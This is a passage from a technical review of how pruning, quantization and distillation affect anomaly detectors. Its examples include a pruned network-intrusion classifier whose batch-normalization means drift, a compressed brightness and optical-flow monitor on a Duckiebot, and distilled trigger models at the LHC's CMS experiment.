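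In these comparisons, Biswas kept the output layers and the transformer's input layer at 80% sparsity and pruned only the other layers more heavily, to avoid extreme sparsity in very small layers. The convolutional network's first layer is also very small, with 192 weights, and removing 80% of them leaves 38. If the remaining weights were random, a filter would lose all three of its weights with a probability of about $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and about 31 of the 64 filters would keep at least one. The actual average was 34.6. A filter without input weights produces the same output for every record, so the rest of the network received information about the traffic through only about 35 filters, most of them with a single weight.

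Biswas calls this input-layer starvation. It is a partial form of layer collapse, the removal of every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed instead. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) define layer collapse in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. They found that random pruning, which removes the same share of weights from every layer, empties the smallest layer first.

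If starvation is the cause, sparing the first layer should prevent the collapse. Biswas tried this in two ways and also tested a gradual schedule, under which weights could return after removal:

| Pruning recipe (80% sparsity, five networks) | First-layer weights left | Macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 192 | 0.542 | – |
| Per layer | 38 | 0.271 | 17 |
| Per layer, first layer left whole | 192 | 0.529 | 2 |
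| Global | 136 | 0.527 | 0 |
| Gradual, per layer | 38 | 0.377 | 8 |
| Gradual, global | 132 | 0.512 | 0 |

Leaving the first layer unpruned prevented almost all of the loss and added 154 weights, or 2.6%, to the pruned network. Global pruning did about as well without increasing the total number of weights, because it removed more weights from the second layer and fewer from the other two. With both methods, the five networks also gave nearly the same result, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 instead of 0.164. The gradual schedule reduced the damage from per-layer pruning by about 40%, but it restored none of the weights it had removed from the first layer.

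Biswas reports that global pruning worked on these networks but offers no theory of why. A likely reason is that common initialization methods give wide layers smaller weights, so a single cut-off removes more from them. Tanaka and colleagues describe this for untrained networks, and some of the difference may remain after training. They also note that global pruning usually gives better accuracy than per-layer pruning. However, it can still remove all of a layer's weights at higher sparsity, so exempting the small layer is safer.

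Biswas then varied the number of weights in the first layer while keeping the rest of the network at 80% sparsity. As a positive control, he did the same to the perceptron, which had withstood heavier pruning overall. Its first layer has 9,984 weights, and cutting these to 998 lowered its macro-F1 by only 0.006.

| First-layer weights left | Convolutional network: loss of macro-F1 | Damaged classes | Perceptron: loss of macro-F1 | Damaged classes |
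|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.013 | 2 | 0.058 | 4 |
| 154 | 0.014 | 1 | – | – |
| 96 | 0.055 | 4 | 0.178 | 13 |
| 38 | 0.271 | 17 | 0.323 | 18 |
| 19 | 0.468 | 25 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.526 | 25 | – | – |

The perceptron collapsed as well, so the problem isn't specific to convolution. But the two columns are not quite comparable, because a convolutional weight applies to every position in the list of features, while a perceptron weight connects one feature to one unit. With 38 weights placed at random, the perceptron would receive only about 24 of the 39 features, so some of its decline comes from missing information.

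The convolutional network's performance seems to depend on how many filters stay connected. Biswas built masks by hand that each kept 96 weights. Macro-F1 fell by 0.018 when those weights were spread over all 64 filters and by 0.212 when they were packed into 32. But with only 38 weights, placing one in each of 38 filters worked no better than ordinary pruning, which leaves 35 filters connected, perhaps because a filter with one weight can no longer combine neighbouring features.

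His prediction that the collapse would begin at a fixed number of weights was wrong. With 38 weights left, the network with 32 filters lost 0.047, while the one with 128 filters lost 0.318. The share of connected filters fits the results better. Losses were at most 0.055 when more than 85% of the filters were connected and at least 0.106 when fewer than 65% were, and he tested nothing in between. But the share alone is not enough to predict the loss. Per-layer pruning at 80% leaves about half the filters connected at any width, yet the loss was 0.436 with 32 filters, 0.271 with 64 and 0.191 with 128.

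### Displaced normalization means

A network that receives its input through half its filters might simply lack the information to tell attacks apart. Biswas found that most of the information was still there. He trained simple linear classifiers on the pruned network's last internal features, and for each collapsed class they reached an AUROC above 90.8%. The fault turned out to be in batch normalization, a step that rescales the output $x$ of each filter:

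$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $x$ in the current batch of records. The layer also keeps running averages of both, which the deployed detector uses. It updates them after every batch, using $\mu \leftarrow 0.9\,\mu + 0.1\,\mu_B$ for the mean, where $\mu_B$ is the batch mean. Since training uses the batch's own mean, the training loss stays low even if the saved mean is wrong.

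Biswas measures the error in a saved mean as

$$\delta = \frac{\mu_{\text{saved}} - \mu_{\text{recal}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{recal}}+\varepsilon}},$$

where the recalibrated values come from a fresh pass over training data. If the variances agree, the error shifts the normalized output by $-\gamma\delta$ for every record. Suppose a filter's output averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the saved mean is 2.385. Then $\delta$ is 0.77, and with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, an average record comes out as −0.77 instead of 0. The later layers then treat average traffic as if it were well below average.

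The largest error Biswas found was 0.77. Among connected filters in the first layer, the median was 0.001 and 95% were below about 0.33, so a few filters accounted for most of the displacement. To repair the networks, he passed 200 batches of 4,096 unlabelled training records through each one and recomputed the saved means and variances. Macro-F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.502, and the number of damaged classes fell from 17 to 1. The worst network's macro-F1 rose from 0.009 to 0.519. Replacing only the means produced the full improvement, while replacing only the variances produced 0.5% of it. Recalibrating only the first normalization layer produced 98% of the improvement.

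Correcting the saved values recovered about 0.232 of the average loss of 0.271. Networks whose first layer was left whole had lost 0.013 anyway, so the lasting loss from removing first-layer weights was about 0.026. A detector with only 38 first-layer weights can therefore classify traffic almost as well as the original. Starvation did most of its harm indirectly, through what happened to the means during the training that followed.

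Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, had already repaired pruned image classifiers by recomputing normalization statistics. In one large network with 80% of its weights removed, accuracy rose from about 4% to 78.9%. Those networks had a different fault from Biswas's detector. They were not trained further after pruning, and removing weights had made each layer's outputs less variable. The saved variances were too large, so normalization shrank the outputs too much, and the effect compounded with depth. If each of 25 layers keeps 90% of the variance, only 7% is left at the end. In Biswas's detector, the variances were nearly correct but the means were wrong. Recalibrating it right after pruning, before the extra training, did not help (macro-F1 went from 0.008 to 0.006).

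It is still unclear why the means drift. Biswas suggests that the running average is noisy when a few filters carry most of the information about rare classes. But when he re-estimated the statistics with the same kind of running average and kept the weights fixed, macro-F1 averaged 0.508, as good as the 0.502 from a plain average over all 200 batches, so noise in the running average alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Biswas says that a direct test would have to track the batch means during the extra training, which he did not do.

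### A second dataset

Biswas repeated the sweep on TON_IoT, a much smaller benchmark with 93,644 records, 30 features and ten classes. The loss again grew with first-layer sparsity. With 38 first-layer weights left, the convolutional network's macro-F1 fell by 0.256, close to the 0.271 drop on CICIoT2023, and four of the ten classes were damaged. The perceptron's macro-F1 fell by 0.353 with the same number of first-layer weights.

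Biswas attributes about 75% of the damage here to the first layer, compared with 95% on CICIoT2023. When that layer was left unpruned and the rest were pruned to 80% sparsity, the network still lost 0.065, five times as much as on CICIoT2023. Recall on scanning attacks fell by 61 points in that condition, so one of the largest losses had little to do with starvation. Recalibration also helped less, recovering 38% of the loss compared with 85% on CICIoT2023.

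The evidence from TON_IoT is weaker overall. The unpruned network scored only about 0.46, and results varied more between seeds. The original order of the traffic may also be lost, so the training and test records are split by file order, which is not a true split by time.

Starvation does not explain all the damage on CICIoT2023 either, because two classes remained damaged even when the first layer was left unpruned. Both are floods that closely resemble another flood using the same protocol, which fits the earlier finding that inputs near a decision boundary are affected most.

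### Wrong labels and false alarms

If networks pruned by the same recipe share their blind spots, an attacker could find those blind spots on his own copies and then use them against a detector he has never seen. Biswas tested this by treating three of his five networks as the attacker's and two as the targets, in all ten possible combinations. He defined a predicted blind spot as an attack that the attacker's unpruned networks recognized at least 50% of the time on validation data and the pruned versions less than 20% of the time. This gave between one and five attacks per combination. He then measured how often the target networks gave those attacks a wrong label, counting "normal" as wrong too:

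| Target network | Predicted blind spots: wrong label | Labelled as another family of attack | Labelled as normal | Random recognizable attacks: wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 47.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% | 19.5% |
| Pruned per layer | 72.4% | 47.7% | 17.8% | 53.5% |
| First layer left whole | 49.6% | 27.3% | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| Pruned globally | 51.5% | 27.9% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Per-layer pruning raised the rate of wrong labels on these attacks by 25 percentage points over the unpruned networks, compared with 2 points when the first layer was left unpruned and 4 under global pruning. This is good evidence that the extra errors come from how the networks were pruned.

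It is much weaker evidence that an attacker can predict where the damage will be. On recognizable attacks chosen at random, per-layer pruning raised the rate by 34 points, more than on the predicted blind spots. Choosing the predicted attacks instead of random ones added 19 points for the pruned networks but 28 for the unpruned ones. The predicted attacks were therefore ones that are hard for any of these detectors on the later test records. ARP spoofing, in which the attacker poses as another device on the local network, was the only attack in all ten sets. Pruning lowered its recall on the test records by an average of just 9 points.

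The results by class are better evidence that blind spots transfer. Pruning damaged the detection of three attacks in all five networks: the Mirai flood, the flood of web requests, and a scan that looks for active devices. Biswas found that the networks shared only about 12% of their surviving weights, so the same weaknesses arose in largely different sets of weights.

The pruned networks labelled 17.8% of the predicted blind-spot traffic as normal, about the same as the unpruned ones (18.8%), so pruning did not let more attacks through undetected. Attacks assigned to the wrong family still set off an alarm, but the alarm has the wrong label, and responders may take the wrong measures. Many of the errors confuse a flood from one source with a flood from many. Biswas keeps these in separate families because they call for different responses. In an earlier version of the test, merging the two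 families reduced the pruned networks' wrong-family errors from 54% to 12%.

Biswas also writes that the collapsed detector misses fewer attacks than the original. This claim is based only on the network described above, in which the share of attacks labelled as normal fell from 4.35% to 0.88%. But that network also flagged 82% of normal traffic, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks. Across all five networks, the share of random recognizable attacks labelled as normal rose slightly, from 3.7% to 5.0%, so pruning did not make the detectors better at detecting attacks. Attribution is still the main failure, since this increase is small beside the 34-point rise in wrong labels.

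After pruning, false alarms rose on average from 28.6% of normal records to 56.3%, but no pruned network was close to that average. Three flagged 80%, 82% and 99% of normal traffic, while the other two flagged 5% and 15%, less than the unpruned networks did. An operator who prunes one detector this way could get either result. The false alarm rate was 30.8% when the first layer was left whole, 34.0% with global pruning, and 33.3% with recalibration. All of these rates, including the unpruned one, are thousands of times the limit for anti-virus engines mentioned earlier, so the experiment is more informative about the effect of pruning than about any detector fit for use.

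### Failed predictions and limits

The preprint lists 82 entries for its pass criteria. The experiments met 38 and failed 34, and the other ten are reference values with no verdict. The failures are less serious than their number suggests. Some of the failed criteria tested whether the perceptron or the transformer would collapse under heavy pruning, and failing those criteria supports Biswas's account. Other results narrowly missed a cut-off.

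Several failed predictions limit Biswas's claims. Besides the fixed number of weights, he had expected a single property of the first layer to predict the damage in both architectures, but in the perceptron neither the number of connected units nor the number of connected features predicted it. He had also expected per-layer pruning to at least double the rate of wrong labels on predicted blind spots compared with leaving the first layer whole, but the ratio was 1.46. One version of the test met this criterion, but it selected and tested the blind spots on the same records, and Biswas advises readers to discount it. He expected recalibration to recover more than half of the loss in the most heavily starved perceptron and on TON_IoT, but it recovered 44% and 38%.

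The study covered one family of small convolutional networks on two benchmarks, with five networks in each condition. It did not test quantization-aware training or the removal of whole filters. Biswas tried two simple forms of quantization on a single network, storing the output layer in 8 bits and storing the whole network in 16 bits, and neither lowered macro-F1. But the 8-bit test left the vulnerable first layer unchanged, so it provides little evidence about quantizing the full detector to 8 bits.

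It is also unclear how often engineers use the harmful recipe, though it is easy to use. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) describes seven pruning methods available in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and six of them compare weights only within a single layer's tensor. *Streamlining Tensor and Network Pruning in PyTorch* (2020) shows how to prune layer by layer before it shows the global method. Biswas found three recent papers on pruned intrusion detectors that describe their method in some detail. None mentions exempting the first layer or breaking down results by class, but he points out that the researchers may have done either without reporting it.

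### Checks before deployment

Biswas recommends counting the weights in the first layer before pruning and, if there are few, as in any convolutional layer with a single input channel, exempting that layer or pruning globally. He estimates that the exemption increases the pruned detector's size slightly, from 49,024 to 49,488 bytes, in a format that stores only the non-zero weights. In the ordinary file format, which also stores the zeros, the pruned and unpruned networks all take up 125,683 bytes, and they all run at about the same speed. This kind of pruning therefore saves nothing unless the device's software skips the zeros.

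Biswas advises that, after pruning, engineers count the filters that still have an input weight and recompute the normalization statistics. The data used to recompute them need to be well mixed. When Biswas normalized with batches of test records in their original order, macro-F1 fell below 0.06 in every network, and shuffling the same records brought it to about 0.51. Recalibrating on live traffic could go wrong in the same way if a single attack fills whole batches. Recalibration can also harm a healthy detector. In one network whose first layer was intact, it raised false alarms from 35% to 45% of normal traffic, so engineers should measure false alarms again afterwards.

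The last two checks concern the evaluation. Results by class would have shown the wrong labels that the binary score hid. The spread between seeds is also a warning sign, and Biswas recommends reporting it. An engineer who had pruned only the best of his five networks would have seen macro-F1 fall from 0.549 to 0.405 and false alarms drop to 5%, and might have attributed the result to the usual loss of performance from compression.

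## A compressed out-of-distribution detector on a small robot

Biswas's intrusion detector was trained on examples of every kind of attack. A robot's camera monitor usually has no such examples, because nobody can list every condition in which the robot's vision might fail. Instead, it learns from normal images and raises an alarm when the camera shows something unlike them, so that another program can stop the robot or hand control to a person. In 2024, Bansal and colleagues compressed two such monitors for a Duckiebot, a miniature car that drives around a model town called Duckietown. The monitor shares the car's four processor cores and 2 GB of memory with the driving software.

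The first monitor checks for unfamiliar brightness. Bansal and colleagues recorded images on four tracks in low, medium and high light, treating high light as out-of-distribution (OOD) and the rest as normal.

### From a camera image to an alarm

The detector is a variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers. The encoder of a VAE instead gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of its latent variables, of which this one has 30. The decoder draws a random value from each of these normal distributions and reconstructs the image from them. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus $\beta \sum_i \mathrm{KL}_i$, where

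$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

measures how far a latent variable is from a standard normal distribution. The design comes from Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They set $\beta$ above 1 because this encourages individual latent variables to respond to a single feature of the scene, such as brightness or rain. Bansal and colleagues used 1.4.

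After training, the engineer discards the decoder and looks for the latent variables that respond to brightness. To find them, Bansal and colleagues ran the encoder on calibration images in which the light flickered between low and medium, and ranked the variables by how much they varied.

For each new image, the detector calculates the KL value of a chosen variable. With $\sigma = 0.8$, a mean of 0.5 gives 0.17 and a mean of 2.5 gives 3.17. The detector then converts the KL value into a p-value, the share of calibration images that score at least as high. If 10 of 200 calibration images score 3.17 or higher, the p-value for an image scoring 3.17 is 0.05.

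Brightness rarely changes for only one frame, so the detector combines the p-values of recent images in a quantity called a martingale. Ramakrishna and colleagues used a window of 20 images:

$$M_t = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=t-19}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

If all 20 p-values are 0.5, $M_t$ is about 0.12. Changing one of them to 0.05 raises $M_t$ only to 0.15. If all 20 are 0.05, $M_t$ reaches about 12 million. Finally, the detector keeps a running total of these values, subtracts a fixed decay at each step, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

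With the best decay setting, the uncompressed detector had an AUROC of 0.852. It caught 95.5% of the OOD cases but also flagged 25.0% of the normal ones, so a compressed version that matches it still raises many false alarms.

### The three techniques separately

Quantizing the weights to 8 bits reduced the model from 67.4 MB to about 18 MB. Dynamic quantization gave the lowest training loss of the three variants but took 90 milliseconds per image. With quantization-aware training, the model took 57 milliseconds per image and had the highest AUROC, slightly above the uncompressed model's.

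Bansal and colleagues pruned the whole network with one cut-off. The loss stayed flat until they had removed about 60% of the weights, but the AUROC began to fall markedly once they had removed about 50%. An engineer who chose the sparsity by watching the loss could therefore stop at 60%, after detection had already got worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect the global cut-off caused the early drop in AUROC, contrary to Biswas's experience, but they didn't try a per-layer rule on this detector.

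The students used for distillation were versions of the original network with layers removed. The original has about 17 million parameters. Removing one fully connected layer left about 7 million. Removing the encoder's last convolutional layer and the matching decoder layer left about 400,000, because the later layers shrank as well. This smaller student had a lower AUROC than the larger one.

These students are autoencoders with their own latent variables, whereas the students in particle physics learn an anomaly score directly. In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) noticed that training the same architecture on different data could change which variables carried the most information. Each student therefore probably needs its own choice of brightness variables.

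### Why training loss does not predict detection

The loss mostly measures how well the network reconstructs normal images, but detection uses only the encoder and a few of its latent variables. Damage to the decoder therefore raises the loss without changing the anomaly score. The loss also adds up errors over a whole image and 30 variables, so damage to one brightness variable can ruin the score while barely changing the loss. This may have happened between 50% and 60% sparsity.

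Even a higher KL value doesn't necessarily matter, because the AUROC does not change if compression raises all the scores by the same amount. Bansal and colleagues explain their detectors' robustness this way, but they support it with average losses, which aren't enough. If the scores also spread out, normal and OOD images can overlap more while their averages stay just as far apart. The brightness detector has some extra protection because its p-values depend only on the order of the scores. Stretching all the scores leaves the p-values unchanged, as long as the engineer rescores the calibration images with the compressed encoder.

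With the second detector, a falling loss can also be a bad sign. Feng and colleagues designed it to detect unusual motion around a vehicle. It computes the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames, over six successive steps. One encoder receives the horizontal motion and another the vertical, and the anomaly score is the sum of their KL values. Bansal and colleagues added artificial rain and snow to half of the test images and treated those as OOD. As they pruned the encoders, the loss rose by similar proportions on normal and OOD images, and the AUROC held steady. At about 90% sparsity, both the loss and the AUROC dropped sharply. With nearly every weight at zero, an encoder gives almost the same output for any input, so the KL values fall sharply for both normal and OOD images.

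### The combined method

Bansal and colleagues combined the techniques to search for the smallest acceptable model. The engineer first chooses 16-bit floating point for a GPU or 8-bit integers for a CPU. The engineer then sets the smallest 50% of the weights to zero, removes the layer with the largest share of zeros, and trains what remains as a student. The engineer repeats these steps until the AUROC falls below a chosen limit, then goes back to the last student that passed and looks for the highest sparsity at which it still passes.

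| Detector | Reduction in execution time | AUROC compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 38% | 1% lower |
| Optical flow, on the GPU | 20% | within 5% |
| Optical flow, on the CPU | 28% | within 5% |

The paper describes only the separate techniques in detail for the brightness detector, so it's unclear which combination produced the 38%. At 16 bits, the optical-flow detector's AUROC stayed near or above 0.9 until only one convolutional layer was left.

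Versions of the 8-bit optical-flow detector with one or two layers beat some with more layers. The search stops at the first failure on the assumption that smaller models are worse, so it could miss a smaller model that would have passed.

### Which anomalies the design rule protects

Every decision in this search depends on the AUROC for a small sample of OOD images. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the engineer needs such images at design time and that these images may not represent what the robot will meet. For the brightness detector, the sample consists of scenes in high light. If removing a layer destroyed the detector's response to fog but not to bright light, the AUROC on that sample would stay the same and the engineer would accept the model. As with the oil stain in the earlier factory example, the score would change greatly on an input that nobody measured.

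A detector that uses only brightness variables was never meant to catch fog. The omission matters more for the optical-flow detector, which is meant to detect dangerous motion, because Bansal and colleagues selected and tested the compressed versions only on rain and snow.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests how misleading one kind of anomaly can be. To save computing time, they cut the detector's input from six steps of motion to one. F1 fell by different amounts on simulated driving scenes:

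| Anomaly | Six steps | One step | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially added rain | 0.959 | 0.706 | 0.253 |
| Rain from the simulator | 0.976 | 0.574 | 0.402 |
| Unusual motion | 0.864 | 0.537 | 0.327 |

A team that tested only with added rain would have underestimated the damage to the other two. This experiment shortened the input and left the weights unchanged, so it's only indirect evidence about compression. But it suggests that the design rule should also include keeping at least one kind of anomaly out of the search and testing the chosen model on it afterwards.

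### Autoencoders that monitor sensors

Industrial plants use autoencoders to watch streams of sensor readings, and here too the effect of compression depends on the data. Pietron, Zurek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Deep Autoencoders for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, pruned and quantized detectors on four benchmarks, two from water systems (SWAT and WADI) and two from spacecraft (SMAP and MSL). Their convolutional autoencoder had these F1 scores, in percent:

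| Dataset | Original | Pruned (sparsity) | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAT | 82.0 | 81.45 (20%) | 81.98 | 80.70 | 16.44 |
| WADI | 62.0 | 56.28 (20%) | 62.06 | 54.52 | 48.20 |
| SMAP | 77.0 | 77.02 (75%) | 77.05 | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| MSL | 57.0 | 57.01 (75%) | 57.14 | 56.45 | 56.1 |

With 4-bit quantization, the detector roughly kept its accuracy on the spacecraft data but almost stopped working on SWAT, although Pietron and colleagues conclude that 4-bit quantization keeps the accuracy of the original. The number format alone can't explain the failure on SWAT, because a graph-based detector on the same data fell only from 81.0 to 78.20.

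Their rounding rule may explain the sudden drop between 5 and 4 bits. The step is a power of two, set by the largest weight, and it doubles with each bit removed. If the largest weight is 0.9, the step is 0.0625 at 5 bits and 0.125 at 4. Any weight smaller than half a step becomes zero, so going from 5 bits to 4 also sets the weights between about 0.03 and 0.06 to zero. A network that depends on many weights of that size could fail all at once. Pietron and colleagues did not test this. They also tried a non-linear method that groups similar weights and stores one value per group, but at 4 bits it gave 16.35 on SWAT, no better than the rounding rule.

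Their pruning method depends on known anomalies, as the robot's design rule does. It creates 16 pruned candidates with different sparsities in each layer, trains them briefly and keeps the one with the best F1. Calculating F1 requires labelled anomalies. They also report only one F1 for each dataset, so we can't tell which faults the compressed detector stopped catching.

### When lower precision helps

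Vision-language models can detect unfamiliar images without an autoencoder. They compare an image with the names of known classes and assign a high anomaly score when confidence in every class is low. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* tests ten such models and 16 quantization methods in more than 700,000 evaluation runs. One of the models, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, often improved when quantized.

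The size of the improvement depends on which runs are counted. With 8-bit weights and activations, ConvNeXt's average change in AUROC over all runs ranged from −2.6% to +0.1%, depending on the method. Among runs that lost less than 2% of their classification accuracy, the range was +2.5% to +18.3%. For the other nine models, AUROC changed little in runs that met this condition, from −3.4% to +0.8%. With 4-bit weights, only 12% of all runs met the condition, and one model's AUROC, averaged over all runs, fell by as much as 25.1%.

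Accuracy and AUROC were almost perfectly correlated in this study, so selecting runs by accuracy also favours those with a good AUROC. An engineer can still use that filter, since it requires only labelled images of known classes and no OOD samples. The quantization method also made a large difference. Simple post-training quantization reduced accuracy by more than 5% in 62.0% of cases, compared with 5.6% for a variant that first rotates the network's internal values to spread extreme ones over many dimensions.

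The proposed explanation for the gains is that rounding obscures texture more than shape. The model's internal features can be split into components and ordered by how much they vary between images. Rounding adds noise to all of them. Noise with a variance of 0.01 hardly affects a component with a variance of 1, but it is as large as the signal in a component with a variance of 0.01. Strongly varying components tend to carry coarse information such as overall shape, and weakly varying ones carry fine detail and texture. ConvNeXt may be overconfident about unfamiliar images that share a texture with a known class, so losing texture could help. In its successful runs, the gap in average confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images grew from 1.08 to 1.43.

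If this explanation is right, compressed detectors should also tend to miss anomalies that differ from normal inputs only in fine detail. In related results from the study, quantized models did worse on sketches and other changes of style, and simple quantization made them rely more on an animal's usual background to recognize it. The OOD results are averages over nine pairs of datasets, so they could hide losses on subtle anomalies. The quantization was also simulated in software. On a GPU, 8-bit inference made one of the models about four times slower, so the gains in reliability do not yet come with the speed a robot needs.

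Quantization can also make a model's confidence score worse at a related task, separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested versions of a generative vision-language model on 100 food photographs, both clean and degraded in 18 ways, using the average probability of the words in each answer as the confidence score. For the two-billion-parameter version, 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 88.8%, but the AUROC for this task fell from 0.95 to 0.80. Each individual AUROC is noisy because there are only about ten errors per 100 images, although the reported values average over many conditions.

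Ferdous then fixed a confidence threshold at which the small 4-bit model answered 90% of the clean images. Under the strongest glare, it answered 65%, and 12% of all images received a wrong answer that passed the threshold. With a 4-bit model of seven billion parameters, no wrong answers passed in the same test. Ferdous doesn't give these figures for the small model at full precision, so we can't tell how much of the 12% is due to quantization.

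### Repairing a quantized vision system

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, tested whether engineers can restore performance lost to quantization without retraining the whole network. They stored the weights of image classifiers for robots in 4 bits. One small transformer's accuracy fell by 0.9 points on clean photographs, from 79.85% to 78.94%, and by 5.62 points on photographs with severely altered contrast, from 39.46% to 33.84%. The experiments measured classification accuracy, but not whether the network can detect unfamiliar images.

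Their repair leaves the quantized network unchanged and adds a small correction to its last layer. If $u$ is the list of features that reaches this layer and $W_q$ its quantized weights, the new class scores are

$$z = W_q u + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A u,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are small trainable matrices, $r$ is the number of dimensions between them, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained them on 5% of the ordinary training images, with no corrupted ones. The correction recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost on altered contrast, but only 0.42 of the 4.30 points lost on random noise. In a test on drawings, the smallest version took up 6 KB, little enough to send to a robot over a poor connection.

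Part of the improvement may come from the correction's extra training rather than from repairing quantization losses. A second network, ResNet50, lost only 0.15 points on one kind of noise, yet the correction raised its accuracy by 7.37 points. Its file had shrunk only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, which suggests that most of its weights had stayed at full precision. Adding the same correction to the full-precision networks would separate the effect of extra training from the repair of quantization losses, but Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

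With 3-bit weights, the correction raised the transformer's average accuracy on four severe corruptions from 12.05% to 14.24%. With 2-bit weights, accuracy on clean images was already down to 4.61%, and the correction added only 0.12 points on the corrupted ones. A new last layer can compensate for distorted features but can't recover information that the earlier layers no longer pass on.

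## Distilled detectors that select collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

A compressed detector at the LHC helps decide which collision data are kept. The collider produces far more collisions than anyone can store, so CMS, one of its large experiments, immediately discards nearly all of them, in two stages described by Gandrakota (2024) in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*. The Level-1 trigger has 4 microseconds for each collision and passes on about 100,000 of the 40 million that occur every second. Software on a farm of processors then cuts these to about 1,000, which CMS stores.

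The Level-1 trigger runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which are chips with configurable logic circuits. An anomaly detector can use only a small part of a chip, and the unit that makes the final decision has 50 nanoseconds to do so. The best detectors need millions of multiplications for each collision, so physicists train a large detector offline and distill it into a much smaller student that runs on the chip.

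If the student misses a collision, one of the conventional triggers may still keep it. But those triggers look for patterns that physicists chose in advance, and the anomaly detector is there for collisions that fit none of them. If the student misses one of these, it is lost unless it falls in the small random sample of collisions that CMS also stores, and a rare process will hardly ever appear in that sample. Physicists therefore have to find the student's blind spots beforehand in simulation, because they can't search the rejected collisions later.

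### Training a student on the anomaly score

The student models at the LHC learn to predict the teacher's anomaly score directly. This is much easier than the teacher's task, because the teacher is an autoencoder and has to reconstruct every part of its input, while the student outputs a single number.

Pol and colleagues proposed the method with the LHC in mind but tested it on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Each experiment treated one digit or type of clothing as normal and the rest as anomalies. The teacher had 19,360 parameters, and the seven students had between 77 and 7,180. On the digits, larger students generally had a higher AUROC. The clothing results were too noisy to interpret.

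They also used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the teacher's and student's scores were. For two equally long lists of scores, this is the average absolute difference after sorting both. If the teacher gives three anomalies scores of 1, 2 and 9 and the student gives them 1, 2 and 6, the distance is 1. If the student gives them 9, 2 and 1, the distance is zero, even though it ranks them in reverse. A small distance therefore doesn't mean that the student flags the same inputs.

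Training the teacher and student together improved the average AUROC and distance. Outlier exposure, the addition of unrelated images, improved them further. The third remedy, adding random noise to the student's training images, needs no extra dataset. It brought the student's scores closer to the teacher's on anomalies but moved them further away on normal images, and overall the student detected anomalies less well.

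### CICADA and the choice of outliers

CMS built a detector called CICADA on this principle. Its input is an 18 by 14 grid of energy readings from the calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles by absorbing them. The teacher has about 300,000 parameters and the student about 10,000, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025). The student learns to predict the logarithm of 32 times the teacher's reconstruction error, rounded to a fixed number of bits. The logarithm keeps a few very large errors from dominating the targets.

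Abson and colleagues write that CICADA and AXOL1TL, a second anomaly detector at CMS, were both deployed in 2023. However, in 2024 Gandrakota reported only AXOL1TL as commissioned for taking data.

The teacher trains on randomly selected collisions and gives nearly all of them low scores, so CICADA's student also trains on some events known to score high. In the 2025 study, these were simulated pairs of top quarks, the heaviest known particles, in which both quarks decayed to leptons (electrons, muons or taus). The researchers then tested the students on top-quark pairs that had decayed in two other ways. Because the test events also came from top quarks, the results are weaker evidence about anomalies that don't involve them.

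The study compares three ways to make the student cheaper. The established method sets the number of bits layer by layer. High-granularity quantization (HGQ) learns a separate number of bits for every weight and removes weights that end up with zero. A logic-gate network replaces arithmetic with simple gates that each take two bits. The chip's basic logic units are called look-up tables:

| CICADA student | Look-up tables (estimated) | Time per collision |
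|---|---|---|
| Bits set per layer | 159,447 | 100 ns |
| Bits learned per weight | 24,947 | 50 ns |
| Logic gates, fully connected | 19,977 | 19 ns |

At trigger rates below 1,000 collisions a second, the student with learned bit widths caught more top-quark events than the established student. The fully connected logic-gate student copied the teacher reasonably well on ordinary collisions but poorly on top-quark events. Gerlach and colleagues suspect it was trained on too few high-scoring examples for such a coarse input. It receives two values for each energy reading, based on thresholds of 0 and 2, although the readings run up to 256. Once the finished circuit reduces those values to single bits, it probably can't distinguish a moderate energy deposit from a huge one. Ordinary collisions rarely contain huge deposits, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal the problem.

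### A normalizing flow as the teacher

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is only loosely related to how rare a collision is. Abson and colleagues therefore use a teacher that estimates the probability density directly. A normalizing flow is a reversible function that turns a complicated distribution into a standard normal one. If it maps an input $x$ to $z$, then

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

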